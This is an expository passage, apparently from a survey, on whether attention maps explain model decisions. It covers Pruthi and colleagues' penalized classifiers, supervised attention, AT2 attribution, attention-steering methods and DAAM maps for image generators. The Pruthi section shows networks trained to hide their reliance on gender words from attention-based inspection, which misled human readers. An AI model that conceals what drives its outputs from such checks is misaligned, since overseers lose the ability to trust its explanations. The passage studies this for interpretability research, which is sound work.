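In the occupation task, the BiLSTM's attention on gender words fell from 50.3 to 0.08 percent and its accuracy did not change. The pronoun task gave the same result, and accuracy there was almost 37 points higher with the words than without them, which leaves little doubt that the classifier was still using them.

A low average over BERT's heads could hide one head with a large weight. Before the penalty, the heads in the occupation task gave gender words an average of 13.9 percent of their attention, but one head gave them 99.7 percent. Pruthi and colleagues therefore also tried penalizing only the head that gave gender words the most attention. Accuracy was then 97.1 percent, and the highest share in any head fell below 0.001 percent, so a reader who checked every head separately would also have seen almost no attention on gender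 words.

Pruthi and colleagues chose the version saved during training that had the largest drop in attention among those within 2 percent of the original accuracy, a selection that favors these results. The experiment shows that training can easily produce networks that use words while giving them little attention, but it doesn't show that every penalized network keeps using those words.

The sentiment task is the exception. Each text was a sentence from a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the chosen words were the entire review sentence. Without them, a classifier can only guess. BERT kept its accuracy under the penalty, but the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9 to 60.6 percent. An even simpler network, which applies attention directly to word vectors, fell to 48.4 percent under a stronger penalty, no better than guessing. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that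 these smaller networks have too few parameters to satisfy both parts of the loss. So when the simplest network gave the review words low attention, it also relied on them less.

Something similar may have happened in a fourth task, predicting from a reference letter whether a graduate school admitted the student. The chosen words gave the student's rank and percentile. With $\lambda=1$, the BiLSTM's attention on them fell from 4.9 percent to below 0.01 percent, and its accuracy fell from 77.5 to 74.2 percent, about the same as a BiLSTM without those words (74.7 percent). After this kind of training, a model that gives certain words low attention may still rely on them fully or not at all, and only the accuracy comparison separates the two cases.

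### Neighboring positions and longer vectors

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways for information to get past the penalty. In a BiLSTM, the recurrent layer combines information from different words before attention is applied, so the hidden state at "practices" can encode that the previous word was "she". The penalty does not apply to attention on "practices".

The simplest network has no recurrent layer, so a pronoun can affect the output only through its own attention weight. In the pronoun task, the stronger penalty cut that weight from 99.2 to 0.8 percent, but accuracy stayed at 99.2 percent. The pronouns' vectors had grown much longer during training, while the BiLSTM's word vectors had not.

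A long vector can get a low weight, even though this network uses the same vector as key and value, because the score depends only on how well the vector matches the query. Suppose the query is (1, 0), an ordinary word has the vector (2, 0), and "he" and "she" have the vectors (−3, 100) and (−3, −100). The scores are then 2 for the ordinary word and −3 for either pronoun. In a text of one ordinary word and one pronoun, the pronoun gets a weight of only 0.7 percent. But "he" still adds 0.67 to the second entry of the output and "she" subtracts 0.67, so the sign of that entry shows the gender.

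To separate the two routes, Pruthi and colleagues took networks already trained with the penalty on the pronoun task and set the remaining attention weights on pronouns to zero. The BiLSTM still classified over 99 percent of the biographies correctly, because it could read the gender from neighboring positions. The simplest network fell to about 50 percent, below the 66.8 percent it reached when trained without pronouns, probably because it had not learned the weaker clues in the rest of the text when pronouns were available in training.

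A low weight therefore means something different in each network. In the BiLSTM, the hidden state at "she" adds almost nothing to the weighted sum, as the low weight indicates, but the word has affected other hidden states. In the simplest network, the word's contribution is not small despite its low weight. Multiplying the weight by the length of the vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, would reveal the word's influence in the simplest network but not in the BiLSTM.

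How BERT still uses the low-attention words is less clear. Its layers would normally mix information between words too, so Pruthi and colleagues let gender words exchange information only with each other, and the remaining words only with each other. Only the special token from which BERT makes its prediction could attend to both groups. Pruthi and colleagues report that networks restricted in this way tend to lengthen the vectors of the low-attention words, but they plot this growth only for the simplest network.

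How a network gets around the penalty can also depend on its random starting values. Pruthi and colleagues trained networks to copy or rearrange strings of symbols, where each output symbol comes from one known input position, and penalized attention to that position. Networks that differed only in their starting values produced different maps. Some put the weight one or two positions away from the correct one, and others put all of it on the first hidden state. When the task was to reverse the string, average attention on the correct positions fell from 94.1 to 0.01 percent, but accuracy stayed at 99.8 percent. Networks with uniform attention reached only 88.1 percent, so attention still helped the penalized networks even though almost none of it was on the correct positions.

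### Three readers

Pruthi and colleagues also tested how people interpret the maps. Three graduate students saw predictions from BiLSTMs that classified people as surgeons or physicians, with the words shaded by attention. All the classifiers were about 96 percent accurate. For 50 predictions from each classifier, the students said whether they thought the person's gender had influenced the result. They said yes for 66 percent of the predictions with the original maps and for none with the penalized maps.

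The students also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the shaded words captured what determined the predictions. The original maps scored 3.00 and the penalized maps 2.67. Maps from a classifier trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method scored 1.00, because they usually put all their weight on a single uninformative word. The penalized maps remain plausible because the penalty on gender words leaves weight on words such as "medicine", which do help predict the occupation.

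Three students are too few to estimate how readers in general would respond. Nobody knows which of the 50 predictions depended on gender, so the 66 percent does not measure how well the students read the original maps. Still, the students agreed with one another almost perfectly, and they took a low weight on a word as evidence that the classifier relied little on it, even though the classifier's accuracy shows that it used gender.

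### Attention trained toward human choices

Other researchers have done the opposite and trained models to attend to words that people consider important. In 2016, several groups did this for translation using word alignments, which match each translated word to its source word. For classifiers, the target is usually a rationale, a set of words that a person has highlighted as the reason for a label. This training often aims to improve predictions, but it also makes the classifier's attention maps look more like human explanations. It is unclear whether the maps become more faithful or only more plausible.

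*Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) reports that human judges rated explanations from supervised attention above those from ordinary attention. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) trained BiLSTMs on three datasets and brought their attention maps closer to human highlights, losing accuracy on only one dataset. Different maps can give the same prediction, which also makes the penalty on gender words possible. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as an advantage because a developer can choose a map that people find plausible.

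Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) also tested faithfulness in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*. They masked the words one at a time to find the one each prediction depended on most, then counted how many words a reader would have to check, starting from the highest attention weight, before reaching it.

Their classifiers judged the relation between two things named in a sentence, such as whether one harms or benefits the other. On a dataset about harm and benefit, a reader of the ordinary maps had to check 8.46 words on average when the prediction was correct. Training on human rationales reduced this to 2.02, and 100 rationales were enough to reduce it to 2.06. Accuracy at telling harm from benefit rose from 80.4 to 88.7 percent. In this case, supervision made the maps both more plausible and more faithful.

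On a second dataset, of opinions in news texts, the same method made the maps more plausible but no better at identifying influential words. Readers preferred the trained map in 34.7 percent of comparisons and the ordinary one in 18.0 percent, with the rest tied. But readers following the trained map would have had to check 16.98 words to find the most influential one, more than if they had checked words at random. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the rationales, which averaged more than four words compared with fewer than two in the first dataset, were so long that they trained attention toward words the classifier did not need.

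Recent work on hate speech gives similarly mixed results. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained one of BERT's attention heads to match the words people had highlighted in abusive posts. They compared the result with ordinary BERT on three measures:

- The match with human highlights, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.130 to 0.539.
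- The drop in confidence after removing the map's top words went from 0.447 to 0.417. A larger drop is better.
- The drop in confidence after keeping only those words went from 0.057 to −0.013. A smaller drop is better.

The map became four times as close to human choices, but removing its top words affected the prediction slightly less than before. The third measure improved, but *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) found in tests with human rationales that this measure captures how the surrounding words affect a prediction, and that a good score does not mean the rationale will help the model classify the text.

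Eilertsen and colleagues also found that the choice of which head to train in layers 6 to 11 hardly mattered. As they increased the supervision strength from 0 to 100, the correlation between attention and human highlights rose from −0.084 to 0.649, while the F1 score stayed between 0.669 and 0.694. If almost any of these heads can learn to match the human highlights with so little effect on classification, a good match is weak evidence that the classifier now decides as people do.

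In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared many versions of such training on English and Portuguese posts. Across the ten English versions they report, the match with human highlights was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removing the highlighted words (about −0.1). Across the nine Portuguese versions, the correlation was about 0.8, though two extreme cases account for most of it. They trained each version with a single random seed, so neither figure is precise.

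### A supervised map in an unchanged model

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) explain in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* how an attention map can improve without any change in what the model depends on. They trained a transformer to classify the sentiment of film reviews and guided its top-layer attention toward words that people had highlighted as rationales. They then compared these highlights with several measures of word importance that training had not targeted. The table gives AUROC in percent, which is the chance that a measure ranks a highlighted word above an unmarked one. The DecompX and ALTI methods trace contributions through all the layers.

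| Measure | No guidance | Top-layer attention guided | Rollout guided, with a strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Gradient × input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| F1 score on test reviews | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |

Guiding the top layer more than doubled the score of its own map, but most of the other measures barely changed. The model could satisfy the training loss in the top layer and continue to use other words in the layers below. Guidance has the same weakness as the penalty on gender words, although here the developers wanted the model to use the words the map shows.

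Guiding the top layer also raised the average F1 score on a separate set of film reviews from 91.0 to 93.1. The unguided measures give little evidence that the score rose because the model had learned to rely on the right words, though a developer could easily conclude that.

For the last column, Ferreira and colleagues guided attention rollout, which combines the maps of all layers, and required the mismatch with human rationales to stay near the lowest value that training could reach. Every measure, including those outside the training loss, then moved toward the human highlights, so the model's reliance really had changed. But its F1 score fell by about three points on the test reviews, and its score of 89.6 on the separate set was also below the unguided model's. The model apparently needed more than the highlighted words to classify well.

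Faithfulness can also be the aim of training without any human highlights. Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, altered the attention scores of recurrent classifiers during training, each time in the direction that would most increase the loss, so that the classifiers learned to cope with such changes. The resulting weights agreed more closely with gradients on all ten of their datasets. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, had the network learn an extra number $s_i$ for each word in the vocabulary and multiply it into the sum:

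$$c=\sum_i \alpha_i\,s_i\,h_i$$

They tested the maps by deleting the top-ranked word and counting how often the decision changed. With the attention used in transformers, adding the simplest version of the extra number $s_i$ raised the share of changed decisions from 8.2 to 11.8 percent when words were ranked by weight times gradient, but lowered it from 5.4 to 4.3 percent when they were ranked by raw weight. Unlike the gradient, a heatmap of the weights doesn't take $s_i$ into account.

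## Reading and boosting attention heads in language models

Current language models have many more attention heads than the classifiers in the last two sections. The open model Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it computes 1,024 attention maps for each text. Researchers read these maps to find out which parts of a prompt influenced an answer. They also change the maps to make a model follow some parts of the prompt more closely. Both uses require choosing which heads to read or change.

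### AT2: one coefficient per head

Suppose a user gives a model a report of a football game, asks how long one kicker's shortest field goal was, and gets the answer "21 yards". Ablation can show which part of the report this answer depended on, but it takes many extra runs of the model for every answer. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) developed AT2, a method that learns from ablations once and then predicts the results of new ones from attention weights alone.

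AT2 divides the prompt into sources, which can be single tokens or whole sentences. For each head $h$ and source $s$, it adds up the attention that a token of the answer gives to the source and averages this total over the answer. If the result is $A_h(s)$, the score of the source is

$$\tau(s)=\sum_h \theta_h\,A_h(s)$$

The coefficient $\theta_h$ sets how much the attention of head $h$ counts. Each head has one coefficient, which is the same for every prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients as follows:

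1. They took a prompt and the model's answer to it, and computed the attention weights.
2. They hid each source with a probability of one half by blocking all attention to it, and recorded how probable the original answer now was. They did this 32 times per prompt, with different random choices.
3. For each of the 32 trials, they added up the scores of the sources that were still visible. This sum was AT2's prediction.
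4. They adjusted the coefficients so that the predictions correlated as closely as possible with the recorded probabilities (converted to log-odds) across many prompts.

With 2,000 training examples, this takes about 64,000 runs of the model. The coefficients all start equal, so training begins from a plain average over heads.

The coefficients can change which sentence ranks highest. For example, if one head gives 0.6 of its attention to the first sentence of a text and 0.1 to the second, and another head gives them 0.1 and 0.8, averaging the two heads ranks the second sentence higher, by 0.45 to 0.35. If the ablations show that only the first head is a good guide, AT2 might learn a coefficient of 3 for that head and 0.1 for the other. The first sentence then ranks higher, by 1.81 to 0.38.

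### How well AT2 predicts ablations

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged AT2 by two measures. The top-5 drop is how much the answer's log probability falls when the five highest-scoring sources are hidden. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of hiding random sets of sources.

On both measures, AT2 did better than averaging all heads or using the size of the gradient. It did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each answer, which takes at least 32 extra runs per answer. These results cover Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, and a reasoning model whose final answers Cohen-Wang and colleagues traced back to the reasoning it had written first. Averaging did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. The gradient baseline used the gradient's size, not gradient times input, so the comparison doesn't show that AT2 beats the saliency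 methods Bastings and Filippova recommend.

AT2 performed similarly whether its coefficients were learned from examples of the target task or from a general collection of instructions, and coefficients learned on tokens also worked for sentences. The location of the useful heads varied by model. In Phi-3.5-mini the large coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers, while in Llama they were spread more evenly.

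Once trained, AT2 scores an answer in less than half the time of one run of the model, even if it has to recompute the attention weights. The scores also passed a check not used in fitting them. Each question in the HotpotQA dataset requires two passages out of several, and the model answered better when it received only the passages that AT2 ranked highest.

This answers part of the 2019 criticism. Jain and Wallace had shown that attention weights agree only weakly with the effect of deleting words. AT2 uses ablations in training to learn how much to rely on each head's weights, so it does not assume that the weights are faithful. Further ablations on new texts then test the result. It also matters less that different maps can give the same output, because an AT2 score predicts the effect of removing a source, and that prediction can be correct even if the model did not need those exact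 weights.

Some of the criticism still applies to AT2. It learns how heads behave on average, so it can be wrong about a particular answer. Its training and main tests use the same kind of ablation, so the tests would not reveal a problem with the ablation itself, such as the model reacting oddly to a text with half its words hidden. AT2 can only reweight existing attention, so it would need enormous coefficients to detect the gender words in Pruthi and colleagues' penalized classifiers.

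*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) also uses the attention of separate heads, but with human judgement as the target. For each word, a small network receives 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, 12 from BERT's classification token to the word and 12 from the word to that token. The network learns to pick out words that people marked as reasons for a label, although a language model marked the training examples for two of the three datasets. On tasks left out of its training, the network's F1 scores against human choices were 0.398 to 0.473, compared with 0.350 to 0.396 for the best of 13 other methods.

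Mihaila prefers this standard to ablation because removing words produces unnatural texts, but it measures only plausibility.

### Why averaging over heads fails

Attention sinks, tokens that draw large weights but contribute little, are probably one reason why a plain average over heads is a poor guide. The average counts a head with most of its weight on a sink as much as any other head. A sink among the sources can therefore rank first, and if the sink is outside them, the head still adds its small remaining weights to the average. AT2 can give such a head a coefficient near zero, but it cannot discount a sink within an otherwise informative head, because the coefficient applies to every token the head attends to.

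Sinks also occur in models that process images. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) blocked chosen heads of a vision-language model from attending to the image and asked the model what the image showed. Blocking heads that attend to sinks lowered the probability of the right answer by at most 0.025, compared with about 0.125 for the heads that mattered most.

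### PASTA: turning down everything else

Reading leaves the maps as they are. In attention steering, the user marks part of a prompt, such as an instruction, and a program changes the attention weights in its favor while the model runs. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced an early method of this kind for language models, called PASTA. In the chosen heads, it multiplies the weights on all unmarked words by a small number $\alpha$ and rescales the weights to sum to 1:

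$$\alpha'_{ij}=\frac{m_j\,\alpha_{ij}}{\sum_k m_k\,\alpha_{ik}},\qquad m_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if word } j \text{ is marked}\\ \alpha & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01, which makes the marked words a hundred times heavier relative to the rest.

To choose the heads, they steered one at a time on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, ranked the heads by the results for each task, and kept those near the top of every ranking. For a model with 1,024 heads, this takes about a million runs per task, many more than AT2's 64,000. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) shortened the search by steering whole layers first and then testing only the heads in the best layers. Selecting 6 of 32 layers this way takes 224 trials in total instead of 1,024.

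In one of the four tasks, the model had to read a biography and give the person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format. Zhang and colleagues marked the instruction at the end of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were valid JSON and the percentage that also contained the right occupation.

| Model | Heads chosen on | Valid JSON | Right occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
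| LLaMA-7B | no steering | 60.0 | 54.9 |
| LLaMA-7B | the other three tasks | 88.2 | 49.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | all four tasks | 96.6 | 85.1 |
| GPT-J | no steering | 28.8 | 25.1 |
| GPT-J | the other three tasks | 46.7 | 34.7 |
| GPT-J | all four tasks | 91.5 | 18.6 |
| GPT-J | this task only | 85.7 | 79.4 |

When PASTA steered heads chosen on all four tasks, GPT-J followed the format much more often, but the share of its valid outputs that named the right occupation fell from almost nine in ten to one in five. Steering had made the instruction more influential and the biography less so. An attention heatmap would show the extra weight on the instruction but not the wrong answers. With heads chosen for this task alone, most of the answers were right again, so the drop in accuracy depended on which heads PASTA steered.

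Steering more heads made the models follow the instruction more closely, but beyond some point the quality of the output fell. Steering every head made LLaMA-7B worse at the JSON task than no steering. Zhang and colleagues recommend steering about 50 to 150 heads.

*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) reports that PASTA at its recommended strength lowered performance on IFEval, a benchmark of easily checked instructions such as a minimum length. However, this rerun used only 10 examples to choose the heads.

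### Boosting every head

Two methods from 2025 steer attention without searching for specific heads. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) presents SpotLight, which steers every head in every layer, but only if the marked words have less than a target share of the attention, usually 10 percent. It multiplies their weights by the target divided by their current share, then rescales. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) presents InstABoost, which uses the same multiplier everywhere. It adds a constant to the scores of the instruction's tokens before the softmax, which is equivalent to multiplying their weights and rescaling.

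These rules have very different effects on the same head. The table shows the marked words' share of a head's attention before and after each kind of steering, with a multiplier of 10 for InstABoost.

| Share before | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 84.0% | 9.5% | 34.5% |
| 30% | 97.7% | 30% | 81.1% |

This arithmetic may explain why steering all heads hurt LLaMA-7B under PASTA but helps under the newer methods. When PASTA steers every head, most heads can lose nearly all access to the rest of the prompt. SpotLight leaves about nine tenths of the attention where it was. InstABoost hardly affects heads that ignore the instruction, which Guardieiro and colleagues give as a reason it doesn't require selecting heads.

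Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and all seven improved on IFEval. Llama 3.1 8B followed all instructions in 51 percent of prompts with SpotLight, up from 42 percent without it, compared with 44 percent with PASTA. When the relevant facts in HotpotQA were marked, its rate of exactly correct answers rose from 54 to 59 percent.

In another test, models were instructed to refuse requests on certain harmful topics and answer everything else. PASTA made two of the models refuse every harmless question that resembled a harmful one. SpotLight largely avoided this with a target of 10 percent, but higher targets made models refuse more of these questions.

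Guardieiro and colleagues compared the three methods on Llama 3 8B. The table shows the share of outputs that met each task's goal.

| Method | AI persona | Emotion | Question answering | Avoiding toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction without steering | 0.860 | 0.693 | 0.625 | 0.640 |
| PASTA | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.560 | 0.580 |
| SpotLight | 0.790 | 0.927 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| InstABoost | 0.925 | 0.880 | 0.625 | 0.620 |

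The clearest gains are in expressing an emotion. In the last two columns, the differences are within the margins of error, and none of the methods improved on the plain instruction. Strong boosting could also make answers less relevant. Llama 3 was told to sound sad and asked, "How do you define art?" With SpotLight's target at 20 percent, it gave a sad definition. At 40 percent, it described its sadness without answering the question.

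### Heads that predict influence and heads that give control

PASTA finds attention heads by steering them, while AT2 learns to predict the effects of ablations. If both methods found the same heads, AT2's training, which takes much less computation, could replace PASTA's steering trials. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not steer the heads with the largest AT2 coefficients, but several other studies have chosen heads by reading them and then steered them.

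Kadir and Sonntag made the most direct comparison, in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. They assembled 12 sets of 100 heads, each chosen by how much attention the heads gave to the part of an image that a question was about. The sets differed in the type of question, the images, and the tokens whose attention they measured. Each set went through two tests:

- In the blocking test, the set could not attend to the image, and they measured how far the probability of the right answer fell.
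- In the steering test, the model saw four photos in a grid. They forced the set's attention onto the photo that contained the answer and then onto a wrong one. The score is the difference in the probability of the right answer.

One set of heads was chosen by how strongly they attended from the words of requests like "Find the truck" to the object in ordinary photos. Blocking these heads lowered the probability by 0.126, while blocking random heads from the same layers had no effect. Forcing the set's attention gave a steering score of 0.148, compared with an average of 0.147 for the random heads. The model needed some of the chosen heads, but none of the 12 sets steered it significantly better than random heads from the same layers.

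The random sets' steering scores ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with a single random set is weak evidence. *Gaze Heads* (2026) relied on such a comparison. It describes heads whose attention moves to another panel of a comic strip when the question shifts to that panel. According to Kadir and Sonntag, the paper found that when these heads were steered toward a panel, answers followed 83.1 percent of the time, while steering one set of random heads did not have this effect. In Kadir and Sonntag's own tests, steering heads chosen this way worked no better than steering random ones, and blocking the chosen heads made no measurable difference. But they used different tasks and forced nearly all of the heads' image attention onto one photo, so gentler steering could still favor the chosen heads.

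The evidence for choosing heads by reading them is stronger in language models. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied prompts in which a system instruction, such as "answer in English", conflicts with a user instruction, such as "answer in French". For each head, they calculated how much each instruction contributed to the model's most likely first token. This measure combines the attention weight with the value vector and the direction in which that vector pushes the output.

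V-Steer selects the heads in which the user's instruction contributes more than the system instruction. In those heads, it lengthens the value vectors of the system instruction and shortens those of the user's. This raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B followed simple system instructions from 6.8 to 83.5 percent. Editing random heads worked less well, and editing the unselected heads worked worst.

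In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) chose heads by a different reading test, which measures how far a head's keys for the same words move when the question changes from irrelevant to relevant. Their method, SEKA, steers only the heads with large shifts, by changing the keys of the marked words. It added 0.03 seconds on prompts of about 4,400 tokens, while PASTA added about one second.

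Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of heads mattered by steering in random directions, either in only the chosen heads or in all heads. Steering only the chosen heads gave better results in 18 of 25 comparisons across five models. On one measure of rewriting pronouns, Qwen3-4B scored 88.7 with the chosen heads steered and 37.0 with all heads steered. But on a task with outdated facts, Qwen3-14B did better with all heads steered, scoring 95.3 compared with 86.3. The comparison also changes the number of steered heads, so it doesn't show whether the better results came from choosing the right heads or from steering fewer of them. Testing a random set of heads of the same size would have separated these explanations.

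Zeng and colleagues' measure includes what a head passes on, while Kadir and Sonntag's selection is based only on where it attends. That could explain why only Zeng and colleagues' heads did better than random ones, although the models, tasks and kinds of steering also differ. *PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that where a head attends can be a poor guide to what it passes on. Ge, Liu and colleagues compared how strongly each head's keys and values respond to the relevance of a question in Qwen3-4B, and found a correlation of only 0.342. The keys responded most in the middle layers and the values in the late ones. A search based on attention maps would therefore miss many heads whose values respond to relevance.

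Ge and colleagues could steer either the keys alone or the keys and values together. Finding a signal in the values did not guarantee that steering them would help. Adding the values raised Gemma 3 4B's score on rewriting pronouns from 89.1 to 90.2, but lowered Gemma 3 12B's score on outdated facts from 98.9 to 93.4.

Researchers still often choose which heads to steer by reading alone. *REAL* (2025) describes probing each head's activations as a widely adopted way to do this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* instead removes each head in turn, measures how much the model's uncertainty changes when it checks facts, and steers the 100 heads with the largest changes. Kadir and Sonntag's results are a good reason to compare the chosen heads with many random sets of heads from the same layers.

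### AT2 scores after boosting

A developer who has boosted an instruction may want to use AT2 to check how much influence the instruction now has. But AT2's coefficients come from an unmodified model, and neither Cohen-Wang and colleagues nor the steering studies tested them on a boosted one.

There are reasons to expect the coefficients to hold after a mild boost. They carried over to tasks outside the training data, which suggests that heads have fairly stable roles. SpotLight raises an attention share from 5 to 9.5 percent, and a head may well give an instruction that much attention in ordinary text. If text influences the answer partly through a head's attention, more attention should mean more influence, and a higher score would be accurate.

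But a head's attention can show which passage matters even if the head does little to pass on its content. In an untouched model, the head may attend to the relevant passage because earlier layers have already identified it, while other heads pass on the content. Its weights would then predict the effects of ablations well and get a large coefficient. A boost raises the weights whether or not the passage is relevant, and so raises the score. For a head with a coefficient of 3, an instruction's contribution to the score goes from 0.15 to 0.29 if SpotLight raises its share of attention from 5 to 9.5 percent, and to 2.5 if PASTA raises it to 84 percent. These increases are the same however the model's answer changed. Kadir and Sonntag's blocking and steering results strengthen this worry, since they show that importance in an untouched model doesn't guarantee control.

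Repeating the ablations on the boosted model would show whether the calibration still holds. It holds if the old coefficients predict the results as well as newly fitted ones do. I expect it is more likely to hold for SpotLight at 10 percent than for PASTA, which moves the weights much further from their usual values.

V-Steer raises a separate problem because it changes the value vectors. If it doubles the system instruction's value vectors in a head, the instruction's contribution to that head's output doubles. But in the first layer V-Steer edits, the attention weights for the first token of the answer do not change, so AT2 assigns the instruction the same score from that head. New coefficients would not fully correct this, because AT2 has only one per head, and V-Steer lengthens one instruction's vectors while shortening the other's.

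## Reading word maps from image generators

A word map from an image generator is easier to check than a map over text, because a reader can lay it over the finished picture. If the patch for "frog" covers a frog, the map has located the animal correctly. This doesn't show that the word "frog" put the animal there or, if the map comes from an early step, that the finished frog will look right. All the maps in this section come from unsteered generators.

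### How DAAM builds a map

Much of this research uses Stable Diffusion, which removes noise with a U-Net. This network shrinks the latent in stages and then enlarges it, computing cross-attention at several of these sizes. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 128 cross-attention heads, so generating an image in 30 steps produces 3,840 small maps for each word of the prompt.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined these maps into one per word. Their method, DAAM, works as follows:

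1. Collect the weights that the image regions give to the word in every layer, head and step.
2. Enlarge each of these grids to the size of the picture.
3. Add them up.
4. To get an outline, keep only the pixels where the sum reaches a chosen fraction of its highest value.

If $\tilde A_{t,l,h}$ is the enlarged grid for word $w$ at step $t$, layer $l$ and head $h$, the map $D_w$ and the outline are

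$$D_w(x,y)=\sum_{t,l,h}\tilde A_{t,l,h}(x,y),\qquad \text{keep }(x,y)\text{ if } D_w(x,y)\ge\tau\,\max D_w$$

With $\tau=0.4$ and a peak of 50, a pixel needs a sum of at least 20 to fall inside the outline. If most of the attention goes to other words and the peak for "frog" is only 5, a sum of 2 is enough. Because the threshold is a fraction of the peak, the outline always contains some pixels, even if the model drew no frog.

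### Comparing patches with outlines

Tang and colleagues generated 100 pictures from ordinary photo captions and 100 from captions with randomly swapped nouns. They outlined the objects by hand and compared these outlines with DAAM's by intersection over union (IoU), the area two outlines share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The table gives the average IoU in percent, with $\tau=0.4$ for DAAM. The 80 common classes are those that Mask2Former, an ordinary segmentation model, was trained on.

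| Method | Ordinary captions, 80 classes | Ordinary captions, all nouns | Swapped nouns, 80 classes | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the whole picture | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| STEGO (no training on outlines) | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| DAAM | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| CLIPSeg (trained on outlines, reads text) | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
| Mask2Former (trained on outlines) | 84.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 |

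An IoU of 60.7 means two outlines of equal size share about three quarters of their area. That is good for a by-product of image generation, but well below CLIPSeg's score.

The test included only nouns whose objects appeared in the picture. It shows that DAAM can locate an object that is there, but not that a bright patch means the object is present. This hardly matters when someone can look at the finished picture. It matters more when a program checks pictures automatically, or when someone reads the map before the picture is finished.

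Tang and colleagues asked 50 people to rate the maps for words without a clear outline, such as "running" or "quickly", on a five-point scale from bad to excellent. Average ratings ranged from 3.4 to 4.2 depending on the part of speech, with nouns, verbs and adjectives close to "good" and numerals and adverbs closer to "fair". The raters judged how well the highlighting reflected the word, which is a test of plausibility. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a different map might explain the same word equally well.

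### Choosing heads

DAAM weights every attention head equally. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026) averages only the heads most relevant to a concept. It ranks heads by a method from an earlier paper, *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*. While the model generates unrelated pictures, the method gives each head one word for each of 34 concepts, such as "animals", and measures the share of the image regions' attention that each word receives. For each head, the concept with the largest share gets a point. After many pictures, the heads with the most points for "animals" are treated as the most relevant to that concept.

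Park and colleagues generated 100 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from prompts such as "photo of a monkey", covering ten animals, and used an automatic segmentation model to outline the animal in each. The table gives the average IoU in percent.

| Heads averaged | $\tau=0.3$ | $\tau=0.4$ | $\tau=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 (DAAM) | 74.9 | 75.4 | 62.6 |
| 20 most relevant | 74.4 | 70.0 | 53.9 |
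| 30 most relevant | 77.0 | 77.7 | 67.9 |
| 40 most relevant | 76.7 | 74.1 | 63.2 |
| 30 least relevant | 66.5 | 61.7 | 46.5 |

The 30 most relevant heads beat the average over all heads at every threshold, by about two points at the best one. But Park and colleagues chose 30 by looking at these same pictures, and with 20 heads the result was worse than DAAM's, so the gain could easily shrink on other pictures. The gap between the most and least relevant heads is much larger, so the heads clearly differ in how well they locate animals.

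Maps from selected attention heads can separate two meanings of a word. In one example, a model given a prompt about a mouse and other office objects on a desk drew both a rodent and a computer mouse. DAAM's map for "mouse" covered both, but the attention heads associated with animals highlighted only the rodent, and those associated with electronics highlighted only the device.

AT2, the language-model method from the last section, also gives heads different weights, but it learns them from ablations. Park and colleagues chose heads by where they attend and graded them against outlines, so their better maps locate the animal more accurately. They did not test whether the picture depended on those heads.

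### Overlapping and spreading maps

Patches for different words often overlap, and this can be harmless. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (Xiao and Legrady, 2026) shows late maps for the prompt "a red apple on a wooden table". The map for "apple" stays on the fruit, the map for "table" spreads over the surface around it, and the two partly overlap. Xiao and Legrady subtract one map from the other to see which word has more attention in each place. In a sample of 1,000 captions, Tang and colleagues found that even maps for unrelated words from the same prompt had an average IoU of 47.5 percent.

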